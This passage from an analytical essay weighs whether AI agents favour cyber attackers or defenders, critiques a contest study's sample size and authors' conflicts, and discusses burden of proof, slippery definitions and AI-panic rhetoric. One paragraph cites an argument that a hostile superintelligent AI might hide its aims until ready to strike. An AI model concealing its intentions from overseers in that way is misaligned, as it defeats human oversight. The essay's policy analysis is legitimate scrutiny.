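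Balassone and colleagues describe the stricter results as near-parity, but 46 runs are too few to establish that. For repairs that kept services available, the data are consistent with anything from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. Under the strictest definition, the range is from a 4-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers. If attackers really had a 13-point lead, a study would need about 150 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

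The study has other limits. People had to step in when agents got stuck, and the model is far weaker than today's best. Two of the seven researchers, including the lead author, work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents. The paper ends with a call for defenders to adopt that software.

Balassone and colleagues present their results as a challenge to papers that claim attackers have the advantage, including a 2025 paper by Guo, Potter and colleagues. They summarise the argument for this advantage as being that attackers need only one working exploit while defenders have to stop them all, that repairs are costly and slow to reach places like hospitals, that attackers can tolerate failure and try again, and that defenders need reliable tools.

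Most of this is about conditions that the contest removed. Its defenders could install a repair within minutes on a machine they controlled, and its attackers had one target and one short attempt. At the contest's 28% success rate, an attacker who tried three separate organisations would get into at least one 63% of the time. The study compares how hard the two jobs are under equal conditions. The papers are about who gains more under the unequal conditions of real organisations, where AI could help attackers more even if it were equally good at both jobs.

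If both sides stopped using the word "advantage", the remaining factual question would be how quickly the contest results change as the conditions become more realistic. Balassone and colleagues suggest adding obstacles such as staged repairs one at a time, which would answer it. Whether a service interruption counts as a defeat depends on whose losses matter, since it might cost a shop an hour's sales but do a hospital patient much greater harm. The sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Balassone and colleagues call claims of an inherent attacker advantage unsubstantiated, which treats equality as the default until someone disproves it, but their own data can't rule out a large advantage for either side.

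### Who has to prove what

A disagreement about the burden of proof can look like one about facts, because both sides talk about evidence. Suppose that publishing a model might cause serious harm costing $19 billion, that blocking it would prevent this harm, and that blocking a harmless model would waste $1 billion. Comparing expected losses gives:

*block if the chance of harm > loss from needless blocking ÷ (loss from needless blocking + loss from the harm)*

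The threshold here is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, so if everyone agrees that the chance is 3%, the model should be released. But suppose someone is averse to risk and counts each dollar of a very large loss as twice as bad. Their threshold is 1 ÷ 39, or about 2.6%, so they would block the release solely because their values differ.

If everyone accepts the 5% threshold but the best estimates of the chance range from 1% to 20%, the decision depends on who has to provide proof. With the same facts and values, the developer can publish the model under a rule that allows release unless someone shows that the chance is above 5%, but must keep it closed under a rule that requires the developer to show that the chance is below 5%.

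The burden of proof could depend on whether the harm would give a warning. Astral Codex Ten argues that waiting for visible harm is foolish when an adversary hides until it is ready, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor and as a hostile superintelligent AI might. Criminal hacking does give a warning, because the victims notice. A state that has quietly entered another country's power networks and is waiting for a crisis does not. One could therefore consistently demand proof both from people who want to restrict a model because of ordinary crime and from power companies that say they don't need protection against sabotage.

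### Definitions that suit a policy

People may often use unclear words deliberately. A company that sells restricted access has a reason to measure what attackers could do with an open model, while a company that publishes weights has a reason to measure what the model adds to those already available. If either definition were ruled out, the company using it would probably find another that supports the same policy.

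*The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) makes a related accusation, that influential commentators use reports of cyberattacks to promote the story about AI they already preferred, by conflating different things and leaving key terms ambiguous. One example is a post by Gary Marcus with a headline about American banks "taking hits" from AI agents. The post drew partly on a report of a sharp rise in AI agents accessing bank accounts. "Taking hits" sounds like an attack, but an agent that logs in to an account could belong to a thief or to a customer who wants help with the bills.

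*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) examines an Axios report that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a catastrophe, which they expected within six to 12 months, most likely as a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access or even power and water. Lawson objects that the press treats the rehearsal itself as evidence of the threat, since such serious people are worried, and that debates about cybersecurity have followed this script for 30 years. The objection is fair, because planning for a disaster doesn't make it more or less likely. But failed predictions about earlier technology are only weak evidence about AI agents that can build exploits by themselves.

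When critics told Lambert that nobody had literally predicted a disaster, he replied that what matters is how people hear a warning, and that officials in Washington had heard "cyber weapon". Chalmers also notes that in politics it can matter a great deal whether the public calls an act "torture" or "terrorism", even after a philosopher has separated the senses of the word. Definitions matter even more in law. If a rule applied to any model that "shifts the balance towards attackers", which companies had to obey it would depend on whether the balance meant the number of break-ins or the chance of a blackout. A dispute over that definition would be about policy, and banning the word wouldn't end it.

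Clearer terms still make it harder to change the subject unnoticed. Before the figures come out, anyone can ask a participant which measure they are using and what result would change their mind. In October, the hosts of Lambert's podcast were asked the second question on their own show. If someone cites the number of break-ins until it falls and then switches to blackouts, that number probably wasn't the reason for their view.

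The October forecasts can serve as a test because they name a period, ending in October 2027, and some of the services that might fail. If no such failure has happened by then and the forecasters simply choose a later date, Lawson's suspicion will look much better founded.
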